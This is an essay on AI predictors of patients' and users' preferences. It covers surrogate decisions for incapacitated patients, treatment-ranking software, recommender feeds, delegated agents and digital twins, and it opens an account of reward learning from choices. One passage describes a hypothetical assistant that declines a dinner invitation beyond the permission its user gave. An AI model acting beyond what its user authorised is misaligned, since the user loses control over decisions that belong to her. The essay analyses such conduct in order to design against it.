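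Enoch answers the second objection by separating the patient's reasons from the doctor's. A doctor may think Christian Science is false and still withhold blood from an unconscious Christian Scientist because he is committed to it. Her reason would be the same if he were a Jehovah's Witness, even though his beliefs would be different. So the fact that he would refuse, given his own commitments, matters in addition to whatever his reasons are.

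Enoch's answer to the first objection depends on why consent matters. Sometimes it protects people from treatment that conflicts with who they are, a concern that he calls non-alienation and that matches authenticity. Hypothetical consent, meaning what a patient would have agreed to, can serve this purpose. But sometimes consent matters because the decision belongs to the person, and hypothetical consent cannot serve this second concern, sovereignty. For example, Enoch's daughter worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, although salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. She could not defend herself by proving that he would decide differently under better conditions.

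Another of Enoch's cases separates a prediction from a choice. A man is as committed to Christian Science as anyone, but if he faced death he would give in and ask for a blood transfusion. If he is awake and asks, Enoch thinks doctors should clearly give it to him, perhaps because the decision is his. If he is unconscious but would have asked, Enoch is unsure. A perfect predictor would report that he would have said yes. If that report could fully replace his choice, the second case should be as clear as the first. It is less clear because only the conscious man has exercised his authority over his own body. The unconscious man's doctors are therefore free to ask whether giving in would have been true to his commitments.

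People can also care about being asked. Enoch borrows an example from Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. You could predict her answer perfectly and still wrong her by acting on it. This should worry anyone who might use a predictor to save time with a patient who is awake. The worry is much weaker in Ruth's case, because nobody can ask her.

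### When a choice conflicts with the person's commitments

Schwan develops the distinction further with two cancer patients, Jack and Jill. Each can have chemotherapy, which might give them up to two more years, or palliative care, which would leave them about six months. Both choose chemotherapy. Jill understands her options, but complications from a broken dental crown have left Jack too confused to grasp the difference in time or how much he would suffer. Normally we should follow Jill's choice and hesitate to follow Jack's.

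Now suppose we know for certain that chemotherapy conflicts with both patients' deep commitments. On Schwan's account, Jill's capacity was evidence about her commitments, and we no longer need that evidence. Sovereignty conflicts with authenticity for both patients, so Schwan concludes that we should make the same trade-off in both cases. He does not say which value should take priority.

A very good predictor would bring hospitals closer to this situation. Suppose its output indicates that Jill's choice doesn't fit anything she has ever cared about. Her doctors should probably tell her so and ask whether she is sure. If she is, nearly everyone would say that they must give her the chemotherapy. By Schwan's reasoning, they would then have to follow Jack's choice too, which is much harder to accept.

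Schwan may underrate what capacity contributes. To control an outcome, a person needs to know roughly what it is. Jill knows that she is choosing months of sickness for a chance of more time. Jack does not, so it is doubtful that he has decided to accept those months at all. His agreement still gives his doctors some reason to follow it, as Dilara's refusal of dialysis did. But he has exercised less control than Jill, which can justify treating them differently even when we know equally well what each cares about. A prediction about Jack's commitments could then help decide his treatment, while the same prediction about Jill could only be offered to her to consider.

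### Annoni's placebo

Substituted judgement, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that this is the ethical choice. A predictor can help only with the question. The usual support for the claim is respect for autonomy, and Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that this support fails. His argument runs roughly as follows:

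1. Respecting someone's autonomy is not the same as giving them the right treatment. It requires a decision that they make themselves.
2. An incapacitated patient cannot make one.
3. So a surrogate who chooses what the patient would have chosen does not respect her autonomy, with or without a predictor.

To support the first step, Annoni argues that if acting on a patient's presumed values were enough to respect autonomy, it would presumably be enough for competent patients too. A doctor who reasonably believed that a competent patient would approve of receiving a placebo could then give her one without her knowledge or consent. Few people would say that this respects her autonomy.

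In their 2025 reply, Earp and colleagues deny that the conclusion about the placebo follows. They hold that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and takes different forms in different circumstances. A competent patient's current choices have clear priority, and deceiving her undermines them however well the deception fits her values. When she can no longer choose, following her directive or her earlier values respects her autonomy less than following a present choice would, but more than relying only on other people's view of her best interests.

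The reply addresses only the deception. If the doctor says the pill is a painkiller, he undermines the patient's choice to take a painkiller. But suppose he doesn't deceive her. He has taken her blood for one test, and he runs a second, sensitive test without mentioning it, because he is sure she would approve. She has made no choice about the second test, so he has not gone against one. If the test needed her consent, he has still wronged her.

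To cover this case, the rule that current choices take priority has to become a duty to ask. If a patient can decide, her doctors must let her, even when they already know what she will say. Earp and colleagues would surely accept this duty, but it doesn't follow from the idea that respect comes in degrees. If a good prediction and an actual choice were two amounts of the same thing, an excellent prediction might sometimes outrank a hurried and muddled consent. It is simpler to say that they serve different values. The prediction serves authenticity and the choice serves sovereignty, which usually comes first for competent patients.

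With that change, the placebo case no longer supports Annoni's conclusion. Authenticity matters for both competent and incapacitated patients, but it does not justify deceiving competent patients, because they also have a decision to make. Annoni is still right that Peter does not exercise Ruth's self-determination for her by correctly guessing what she would choose.

Earp and colleagues also object that many accepted practices would be wrong by Annoni's standard, such as advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions, and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. The first three are weak counterexamples, since in each the patient agreed to something earlier, if only in general terms. Emergency treatment is closer to acting on a prediction, but Annoni could justify it by the good it does the patient. The unconscious Christian Scientist is a better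 counterexample, because if doctors have a reason to let him die without blood, it cannot be that doing so is good for his health.

Annoni could answer that the reason is respect for the man's identity. He thinks that honouring a patient's unique identity and easing the burden on surrogates could justify developing predictors. The disagreement is then partly about a word, because what he calls honouring identity is close to what Schwan calls authenticity, which Schwan counts as part of autonomy. Enoch also counts it as part of autonomy, and says that the label does not matter. A hospital might still treat autonomy and identity differently if it regards autonomy as a claim the patient has against it and identity as one good among many.

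Easing the burden on surrogates is a weaker justification for using a predictor. A predictor no more accurate than a coin toss could comfort Peter just as well if he trusted it. Relief for relatives therefore counts in a predictor's favour only if using it is also fair to the patient.

### Authorising a stand-in beforehand

The placebo case is different if the patient tells her doctor in January that he may sometimes give her a placebo without saying when. If he does so in March, she has little to complain about. People who join blinded drug trials agree to something similar. The doctor may have been just as sure of her approval before January, but only her agreement gave him permission. People who expect to lose capacity can use this difference between predicted approval and permission in at least three ways.

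Suppose that at 75 Ruth had written that if she ever lost capacity, her doctors should run a particular system on her records and follow its recommendation. The recommendation would still be an inference, as likely to be wrong as it would be without her instruction. But by following it, her doctors would be carrying out her decision, which included accepting that risk. For her choice to be informed, she would need to know roughly how often the system is wrong, which decisions it would cover and what information it would use. If its makers later replaced the system, her consent might not cover the new one.

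In April 2026, Earp and colleagues took a more cautious position. They would use a P4 by default when the patient is known to have wanted it, and otherwise let families decide whether and how to use its output. They also want human surrogates and doctors to remain responsible for the decision. This is sensible when the patient said only that she wanted her family to have the prediction. But if she told her doctors to follow it, a son who ignores it because he finds it upsetting is overriding her.

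She could also have used a predictor to write a directive. Earp and colleagues report that Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested a P4 could draft one for the person to edit and approve while she still has capacity. This would turn the system's predictions into her own decisions, and might help people who never write a directive because they don't know where to start.

Signing the draft would make its answers Ruth's own choices only if she considers each one. Suppose the system gets 70% of the 20 answers right, leaving six wrong. If Ruth catches half of the errors, she signs three instructions that she doesn't agree with, and her doctors will later give them more authority than they would have given the predictions alone. In experiments on choice blindness, many people defended opinions that researchers had secretly reversed, which suggests that catching only half is not too pessimistic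 an assumption. A safer procedure would have her answer the most serious questions before she sees the system's predictions, and then discuss any differences.

Funer and Hempeler go further, and would put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what they would have written. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have had limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that advance care planning affects decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. This seriously weakens the case for putting that much effort into directives, but not the case for ranking a patient's choice above a prediction. If a patient has made a clear choice, her doctors should follow it, even if efforts to get more people to make one have mostly failed.

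The third possibility is to entrust the decision to a relative, which a person might do for two different reasons. Ruth might appoint Peter because she thinks he knows what she would want. In that case his job is to choose what she would have chosen, and evidence that a predictor does this better is evidence that her plan isn't working. Or she might want Peter to decide because he is her son and will have to live with the outcome, and be content with whatever he chooses in good faith. Then his decision doesn't have to match the one she would have made. A hospital that overruled him because a predictor gave a 90% chance that she would choose ventilation would repeat the mistake of Sharadin's ethics board. The survey respondents who put their family's involvement first even when the family doesn't know their wishes may have had something like this second reason in mind.

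A prediction could take the decision away from Peter without anyone overruling him. Earp and colleagues discuss a worry raised by Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and others that relatives will find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer to such a painful question. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh adds that a relative who disagrees may feel a greater burden of proof. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect families to give evidence for their views, and that a disagreement with the P4 might reveal that a relative is following his own wishes. This is a fair reply if Peter's task is to report what his mother would have wanted, but if she simply gave him the decision, he owes nobody such evidence. Having Ruth state on a form which of the two she meant, and whether Peter should see a prediction at all, would prevent much of the difficulty.

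Ruth never appointed Peter. His authority would come from the law's default rule, not from anything she did. She may have assumed that the doctors would ask him and been happy about it, but that is another inference about what she would have wanted.

### Patients with nobody to speak for them

Some patients, such as Mr T, the 88-year-old man with throat cancer, have no directive and no relatives or friends. Mr T made no decision that a predictor could override, and nobody knows him well enough to interpret his values. Earp and colleagues argue that for such patients even a P4 no more accurate than an ordinary surrogate could be a major improvement, because it would provide some information about the patient's own preferences when there would otherwise be none.

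In practice, the patients who most need a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), those with no surrogate, would tend to get the least personal one. Earp and colleagues would like people to permit the use of their emails and records in advance. Failing that, they suggest asking a surrogate for permission or using only what is public. If a patient has no surrogate, there is nobody to ask, and an old man with no family may have published very little.

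The proposal to let an algorithm decide for patients with no legally authorised surrogate would make its prediction the decision, rather than evidence for one. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, an accurate algorithm would take precedence even over family members. *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences*, Bravo and Bernier's review of 65 publications, favours developing predictors only if they support human decision-making rather than replace it.

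That condition is hardest to meet for patients like Mr T, who have no family to object to the prediction. For them, a soft default becomes a hard one without anyone deciding that it should. The hospital would have to give someone the job of objecting, preferably a person outside the treating team with no interest in freeing the bed.

That person should first find out what can still be known from neighbours, a family doctor, old records, and anything the patient can communicate now. Earp and colleagues agree that a patient's current attitudes deserve attention even when he lacks capacity, as clues to his earlier values and sometimes in their own right. If he might recover the ability to decide, doctors should, where they can, choose a treatment that keeps his options open so that he can decide for himself. After that, it is reasonable to rely on a prediction, which is probably better than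 relying on the personal views of whichever doctor is on duty. This would not be following the patient's will, since he never expressed it, but someone would have tried to treat him as he would have wanted and would be answerable for the result.

### What doctors think

Many of the doctors who would have to use these systems are uneasy about them. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, asking them to imagine a program that predicts an incapacitated patient's preferences from her medical record. The program would be used when there is no valid directive and her wishes are largely unknown, which is the situation in which the case for using a predictor is strongest.

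The respondents were sceptical of the program but did not reject it outright. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to understand and retrace how it reached its result. Those who cared more about this were slightly less willing to accept the program. Doctors who found ethically difficult situations stressful were slightly more favourable, with a correlation of 0.10.

Nearly all of them, 394 of the 400, also wrote something about the opportunities or risks:

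| What doctors hoped for or feared | Number who raised it |
|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 |
| More objectivity and less bias | 88 |
| Other benefits to the process | 50 |
| De-humanised decisions | 146 |
| Doctors relying on the program too much | 55 |
| Wrong predictions | 46 |

About three times as many doctors worried about de-humanisation as about errors, so better accuracy alone would probably not win them over. Some of those worried about de-humanisation objected that a decision based on demographic data is not an individual one, and a P4 might partly satisfy them. It would do less to satisfy those who think a person should decide.

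Benzinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may disagree because they understand autonomy differently. If autonomy means sovereignty, a predictor does not support it, since it does not help the patient weigh her options or decide. They add that a human surrogate would then be just as pointless. If autonomy means authenticity, a predictor could help, though less so for patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or background. The survey did not test this explanation. Its respondents also came from an online panel and were 69% male, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than German doctors in general.

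One doctor wrote that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate too, and that the program would not take them into account. But a predictor trained on people's actual choices could also predict irrational ones. The objection applies better to a P4 that relies on a patient's deeper values instead of her likely choice, as Earp and colleagues now intend. While a patient is competent, her doctors must accept a refusal based on a fear she is ashamed of, but such a P4 would disregard that fear once she lost capacity. If she wanted her doctors to respect even her irrational refusals, she would need to say so before then.

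The same doctors had a much higher opinion of clinical ethics services, in which trained staff help the treating team and the family discuss a hard case. About 82% had access to one, and 92% of those without access wanted it. One respondent valued these meetings because everyone sets aside pressures of time and money to ask whether the treatment is good, makes sense, and is what the patient wants. A prediction could inform that conversation, but a hospital short of time might be tempted to replace the conversation with the prediction.

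## What should decision support do for people who can still decide?

Joan refuses dialysis to spare her daughter Claire. She still has the capacity to decide, so her refusal stands even if a system predicts a different answer.

However, the prediction might also change Joan's answer. If she reads that people like her usually accept dialysis, she may begin to wonder whether she is being unreasonable. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a system respects people. Suppose a system correctly predicts what 70 of 100 patients would choose without its help. It then shows each patient its prediction, and 15 of the other 30 go along with it. Its predictions now match 85 of the 100 choices, although it has no new information about any of the patients. Some of those 15 people may have changed their minds for good reasons, while others may just have given in.

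### What each view asks of each role

A system can inform Joan, recommend an option, set a default or act for her. The three views of autonomy ask for different things in each role:

| Role | Preference-satisfaction view | Endorsed-reasons view | View that nothing replaces her own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give the facts that help her get what she prefers | Include facts that bear on her own reasons, such as the hospital minibus | Answer her questions and let her compare the options |
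| Recommend | Recommend what she would most likely prefer | Give the reasons, so that she can reject them | Recommend only if she wants a recommendation |
| Set a default | Choose what she would most likely prefer | Choose it for reasons she would accept, and state them | Tell her about it and make it easy to refuse |
| Act | Act when a mistake is unlikely enough, given what it would cost | Act only while her reasons still apply | Act only as far as she has authorised |

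The views disagree most about defaults. If a default suits 95% of people and nobody notices it, the preference-satisfaction view gives little reason to object. But someone who never noticed a default has not chosen anything, even if she would have chosen the same option.

### Treatment rankings with built-in values

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examines Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatments for cancer patients. It used a patient's records to sort her options into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ordered them by disease-free survival, so the ranking put living longer ahead of anything else she might want.

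Some patients with terminal cancer would choose comfort over more chemotherapy, but the system would rank their options as if they wanted to live as long as possible. McDougall also worries that patients and doctors will treat the ranking as the right answer and not notice the value judgement in it. They could still discuss the patient's values after seeing the list, but McDougall thinks those values should determine the ranking from the start. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would rank the options differently for patients who value different things.

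Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall was criticising one version of one product. Software that can analyse huge amounts of data might fit treatment to a patient's values better than an overworked oncologist does. Di Nucci also argued that Watson only gave advice and left the decision to the doctor and patient. Doctors, too, can pressure patients by how they present the options.

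The distinction between advice and decisions matters, but the ranking can still do harm as advice. If a screen shows dialysis in green and care without dialysis in red, Joan can still refuse dialysis, but she has to reject what looks like the correct answer. Doctors can present the choice in the same way, which is a reason to worry about them as well.

Di Nucci worried that under McDougall's remedy, software that includes the patient's values in its calculations may give advice that is opaque and no longer purely medical. Designers could avoid this by keeping the medical estimates separate from the patient's values. Suppose one treatment gives a patient 20 months, 12 of them ill, and another gives her 14 months, two of them ill. If a month of illness is worth a fraction *w* of a good month to her, the first treatment is worth 8 + 12*w* good months and the second 12 + 2*w*, so the second ranks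 higher when *w* is below 0.4. The software could supply the estimates, let her set *w*, and show her the value at which the ranking changes.

Some values don't fit on such a scale. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses a patient who would accept chemotherapy only if it gave her enough time to see her granddaughter born. She needs to know her chance of living until then, which a ranking by average survival would not show. Even if the system recommended the option that suited her values, it would have to give reasons to help her see that the option suited them.

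Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring such a system's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices fit the values they hold. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids. It would be a useful test of authenticity, but it would miss a loss of sovereignty, since a system that chose for patients without asking could score very well.

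There is not yet good evidence that AI improves shared decisions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a systematic review whose 39 publications were too varied to combine into one estimate. In another review, which covered 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and bias. Patients also have complaints about doctors. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* reports a survey about several sources of advice, in which patient-centredness and autonomy came up more often in comments about doctors (11%) than in comments about AI (6%).

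### Choosing how to decide

Patients also differ in how much help they want. Abernethy (2026), in *Choosing how to decide*, proposes that clinicians let them choose between two forms of shared decision-making. In the narrow form, the clinician explains the options and asks what the patient prefers, without challenging her answer. In the broad form, the clinician also takes part in the reasoning. The clinician first gives the basic medical facts as neutrally as possible, and then asks which form the patient wants. If she chooses the broad form, the clinician asks four more questions:

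- Who should guide the discussion?
- May the clinician question whether a treatment really fits her values?
- May the clinician question some of the values themselves?
- Does she want a recommendation, if the clinician has one?

The patient can change her answers at any time. Joan might welcome questions about whether a treatment fits her values but not about the values themselves. Her doctor could then ask whether refusing dialysis would really make Claire's life easier, but should not suggest that Joan's husband taught her to see herself as a burden.

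Abernethy defends the proposal only for certain decisions at the end of life. The stakes must be high, no option can be clinically better than the rest, and the clinician must know the patient well and have the time and skill to do this. Even then, critics may say that a recommendation unduly influences the patient. Yan Zhou and Wayne Shelton, for example, argue that decisions about dying are too personal for doctors to recommend options. Abernethy answers that a loving spouse can recommend another round of chemotherapy without doing anything wrong, and that a patient who asks for her doctor's opinion and doesn't get it may feel abandoned.

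Abernethy's main answer is that the patient has consented to being influenced. Someone who agrees to an operation doesn't have to approve each incision, and someone who knowingly chooses the broad form similarly accepts the kinds of influence it involves. This is convincing if the patient chose freely. But Abernethy recognises that a patient who always defers to doctors may ask for a recommendation out of the same deference.

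Software could ask the same four questions, but the case for letting it recommend an option would be weaker. Abernethy tells clinicians not to recommend anything unless they are confident which option fits the patient's values. A ranking system that has only Joan's file has little basis for such confidence, but it will rank her options anyway unless its designers let it decline.

### Clicks and what people say they want

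Social media platforms rarely ask such questions. Their recommender systems, which select what each user sees, mostly infer what people want from what they click on, watch and reply to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

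In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The model works as follows:

1. Each item is worth *v* to system 2 on average, while the user's time is worth *W* per item elsewhere.
2. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*, so it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.
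3. Each item hooks system 1 with probability *p*, and the user then goes on to the next item automatically. After system 2 has had enough, the user therefore stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*.

The average session lasts 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Its net benefit to the user is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). If this is negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform.

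For example, let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9. If nothing hooks system 1, the user sees ten items and gets a benefit of 10. If *p* rises to 0.8, the user sees 14 items but the benefit falls to 6. At 0.9, the user sees 19 items and the benefit is 1. The user quits at 0.92, but until then a platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform had offered content that held system 2's interest for 14 items, without hooking system 1, the benefit would have risen to 14. The platform cannot distinguish this session from the 14-item session worth only 6 by length alone. The problem arises even though the platform in the model is trying to make its users happy.

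The model assumes that the forward-looking preferences are the ones that count. This fits Tom's case, since he hates his drinking when sober. But someone who meant to watch one video and watched ten may be glad afterwards that she did, and on Christman's account of endorsement, the wish to keep watching could then be her own.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter, now X, selected for its users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all of these tweets in random order and said for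 each whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The results below show how the engagement-based tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary):

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How users felt about their opponents after reading | −0.17 |
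| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, so clicks had some value as evidence, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues model this kind of conflict between what people prefer and what they do.

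Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. So asking people what they want does not ensure they get what they would endorse on reflection, because someone may sincerely ask for tweets that insult the other party. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and a platform could have found more civil ones.

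Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in posts with the values that 715 American users of X said they held. This newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, traces the mismatch to tensions in how people engage.

Twitter let users switch to the chronological timeline, which gave them some control over what they saw. But they could choose only between two timelines that Twitter had designed. To get the civil political tweets they might have preferred, they would have needed a way to specify the criteria used to rank tweets.

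### How well do agents and digital twins match people?

A user can scroll past a bad recommendation, but may not even see a mistake by an AI agent, software that can buy things or send messages on her behalf. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well such agents choose for the people they represent. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an agent. They then made 13 new choices, which the agents had to match, and one of the agents' choices could determine their bonus. These were the results with Claude Opus 4.5:

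| What the agent knew about the person | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Much of the agents' success thus came from knowing how people in general choose. Participants also had to pick which of the two informed agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than guessing.

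When a person's earlier choices and her instructions pointed to different lotteries, an agent that had both followed the instructions 67% of the time on Claude but only 49% on GPT-5.4. On the preference-satisfaction view, the agent should follow whichever is the better guide, and the earlier choices were slightly better. But setting aside a person's instruction because of her past behaviour resembles what Sharadin's ethics board did to the patient's directive. The agent should point out the conflict and let her resolve it.

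A digital twin is a language model that is given information about one person and meant to answer as she would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for models that had only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20. Newer models may do better, but in this study a questionnaire that takes over two hours to complete added very little accuracy beyond demographic facts.

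These weaknesses would matter a great deal if twins voted. Suppose a town has 600 homeowners and 400 tenants, all of whom vote. Among the homeowners, 306 prefer plan A and 294 prefer plan B. Among the tenants, 40 prefer A and 360 prefer B. Plan B should win by 654 votes to 346. But if each twin's only data is whether its owner is a homeowner or a tenant, and it votes for the plan most of that group prefers, A wins by 600 votes to 400. The twins would choose the wrong plan despite predicting 666 of the 1,000 voters correctly. Even if twins predicted every vote correctly, people would lose their own vote unless they had authorised their twins to cast it.

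People might correct their agents by helping to design them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy. Most came to think that their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But in a later survey, agreement between the agents' answers and their own was mixed. The agents were also more decisive and more alike than the people were. Fell argues that helping with the design can make people trust an agent without making it more accurate, though 12 people are too few to show how common this is. Most people also don't have settled views about energy tariffs, so an agent may supply a preference they didn't have.

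### Matching decisions or reasons

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came close to testing the preference-satisfaction view against the endorsed-reasons view. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors answered each one. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because going would show that she cared, and another because it would help her reputation. The third told her to stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

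When people chose which advisor to ask, 40% of the time they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the advisor that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. This preference weakened when they chose advisors for new tasks.

The result gives some support to the endorsed-reasons view, at least for advice. But the researchers inferred each person's "own" decision from the questionnaire and never asked people what they would do about the party, so some may have liked the third advisor because it recommended what they would actually have chosen.

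The findings about how much authority people will give an advisor are clearer. Participants declined to use any of the advisors in 12% of cases when the task was to consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting tasks used the same six situations, unlike the drafting tasks, so the difference between 12% and 38% is good evidence that people will take advice from a system they would not let act for them.

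### When people see the prediction

An agent that shows its prediction before acting gives its user a chance to object, but may also influence her. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested this with Newcomb's paradox, in which a person takes either one closed box or that box plus another containing a small sum. In the standard version, the closed box contains a large prize only if a predictor expected her to take it alone. People played five rounds and learned after each what an AI had predicted. In one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and more of them did so over the rounds. Behaviour hardly changed in the other group, where the AI always predicted that they would take one.

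The researchers describe the first result as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the experiment does show that an arbitrary prediction can come true because it was made. It doesn't show that people gave in to the prediction, because under the standard rules the closed box would always have been empty for that group, and anyone who noticed had a good reason to take both boxes.

Another experiment, in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), showed people AI-generated versions of their future selves. This made them considerably more likely to change a decision, and the effect was strongest when they saw both sides. They may have thought more carefully after seeing a future they had neglected, so changing their minds doesn't by itself show that they were manipulated. But those who changed their decision reported weaker intentions afterwards, which is a reason to let people wait before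 acting on a new decision.

### An invitation to dinner

Suppose Helen's assistant learned to decline dinner invitations during the year she stayed home to look after her father. He has since moved in with her brother. Her old friend Dev invites her to his fiftieth birthday dinner, and the assistant estimates a 90% chance that she would decline.

On the preference-satisfaction view, the system should ask Helen if the expected harm of a mistake is greater than the burden of asking. Suppose answering takes her one minute, and she would give up five hours to avoid missing the dinner by mistake. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 300, and here it is 1 in 10. If she would give up only two minutes to avoid missing a sales webinar, asking is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%.

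The 90% is also out of date, because Helen's reason for staying home that year no longer applies. The assistant should ask about the reason as well as the dinner. It could tell her that she declined most evening invitations last year, usually because of her father, and ask whether that is still true. Her answer would correct its predictions about many later invitations, so it would have to ask her less often.

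Decision support should show her Dev's message, the date and any clash in her calendar before the prediction. She can then make up her own mind, and look at the prediction afterwards if she wants to.

A refusal is hard for Helen to take back, because even if Dev still has a seat for her, he will know that she said no. The assistant should keep its reply as a draft until Dev needs an answer, and if Helen hasn't responded by then, ask him for more time instead of declining. It should never invent an excuse for her. It could decline webinars at once and keep a list of them for her to check, since she can usually sign up again.

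Helen's permission matters as well as the assistant's accuracy. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students, separates dissatisfaction with an agent's errors from dissatisfaction when it goes beyond what the user authorised. If Helen let the assistant answer only sales messages, declining Dev's invitation would overstep her permission, even if she would have declined it herself. If she had let it answer her friends too, a wrong refusal would be a serious error but within her permission.

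### The burden of being asked

If the assistant asked Helen 20 one-minute questions a day, she would spend about 120 hours a year answering them and would probably stop reading them properly. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, which discusses language models in medical consent, warns that choosing whether and how to use such a tool adds to a patient's mental workload, and that people may click through it as they do with terms and conditions. Constant questions could leave Helen with less control, because the assistant would have her approval for decisions she hadn't considered.

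Delegating can also be an autonomous choice. Abernethy points out that doctors let a capable patient choose between two treatments by tossing a coin. If Helen may leave a decision to chance, she may surely leave it to software that is usually right. One of Fell's participants, who found energy tariffs baffling, would have been happy to let AI find the best one. At first, all 12 participants wanted an agent that would act only with their explicit permission, but some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) recommends letting people have an agent carry out a task while they choose when it must get their approval.

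So even if nothing can replace a person's own choice, Helen can let a system answer some invitations for her, as long as she decides what to hand over. A patient can similarly authorise a predictor before losing capacity, though Helen can also change her mind later. But she needs to know what she is agreeing to, and Ellis and Huang's participants were poor judges of which agent would serve them better.

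The assistant could make predictions silently for a month while Helen answers her own messages. If it then reports that it was right about 98 of 100 webinars but only six of ten invitations from friends, she might let it handle the webinars and answer her friends herself. It could still ask her about one webinar in 20, without showing its prediction, to check whether her preferences have changed.

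## What should value learning infer from people's choices?

Helen's assistant had a year of declined dinners to learn from, but the refusals did not show that she was staying home for her father. Value learning often has this problem because its most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from records of what people chose. People compare two of a chatbot's answers, or two routes a robot took, and pick the one they prefer. From many such picks, software estimates a reward function, which gives every option a score. Developers then train the system to produce options with high scores.

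### From choices to scores

To get scores from choices, researchers have to assume something about how the two are related. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train a simulated robot that steers around obstacles. The model gives the probability that a person picks option *a* over option *b*:

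P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

P(a over b) is that probability, R(a) and R(b) are the reward function's scores for the two options, and exp(x) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the difference between the scores matters. If they are equal, the person picks *a* half the time. If *a* scores 1 higher, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 higher, about 95%. So the model allows for people sometimes picking the option they value less, mostly when the two scores are close.

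Learning a reward function means working backwards:

1. Start with an arbitrary reward function.
2. For each recorded choice, use the formula to calculate the probability of the option the person actually picked.
3. Adjust the function so that these probabilities rise. The standard measure of fit is the average of −log P over all the choices, and lower is better.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving, then test the function on choices that played no part in the training.

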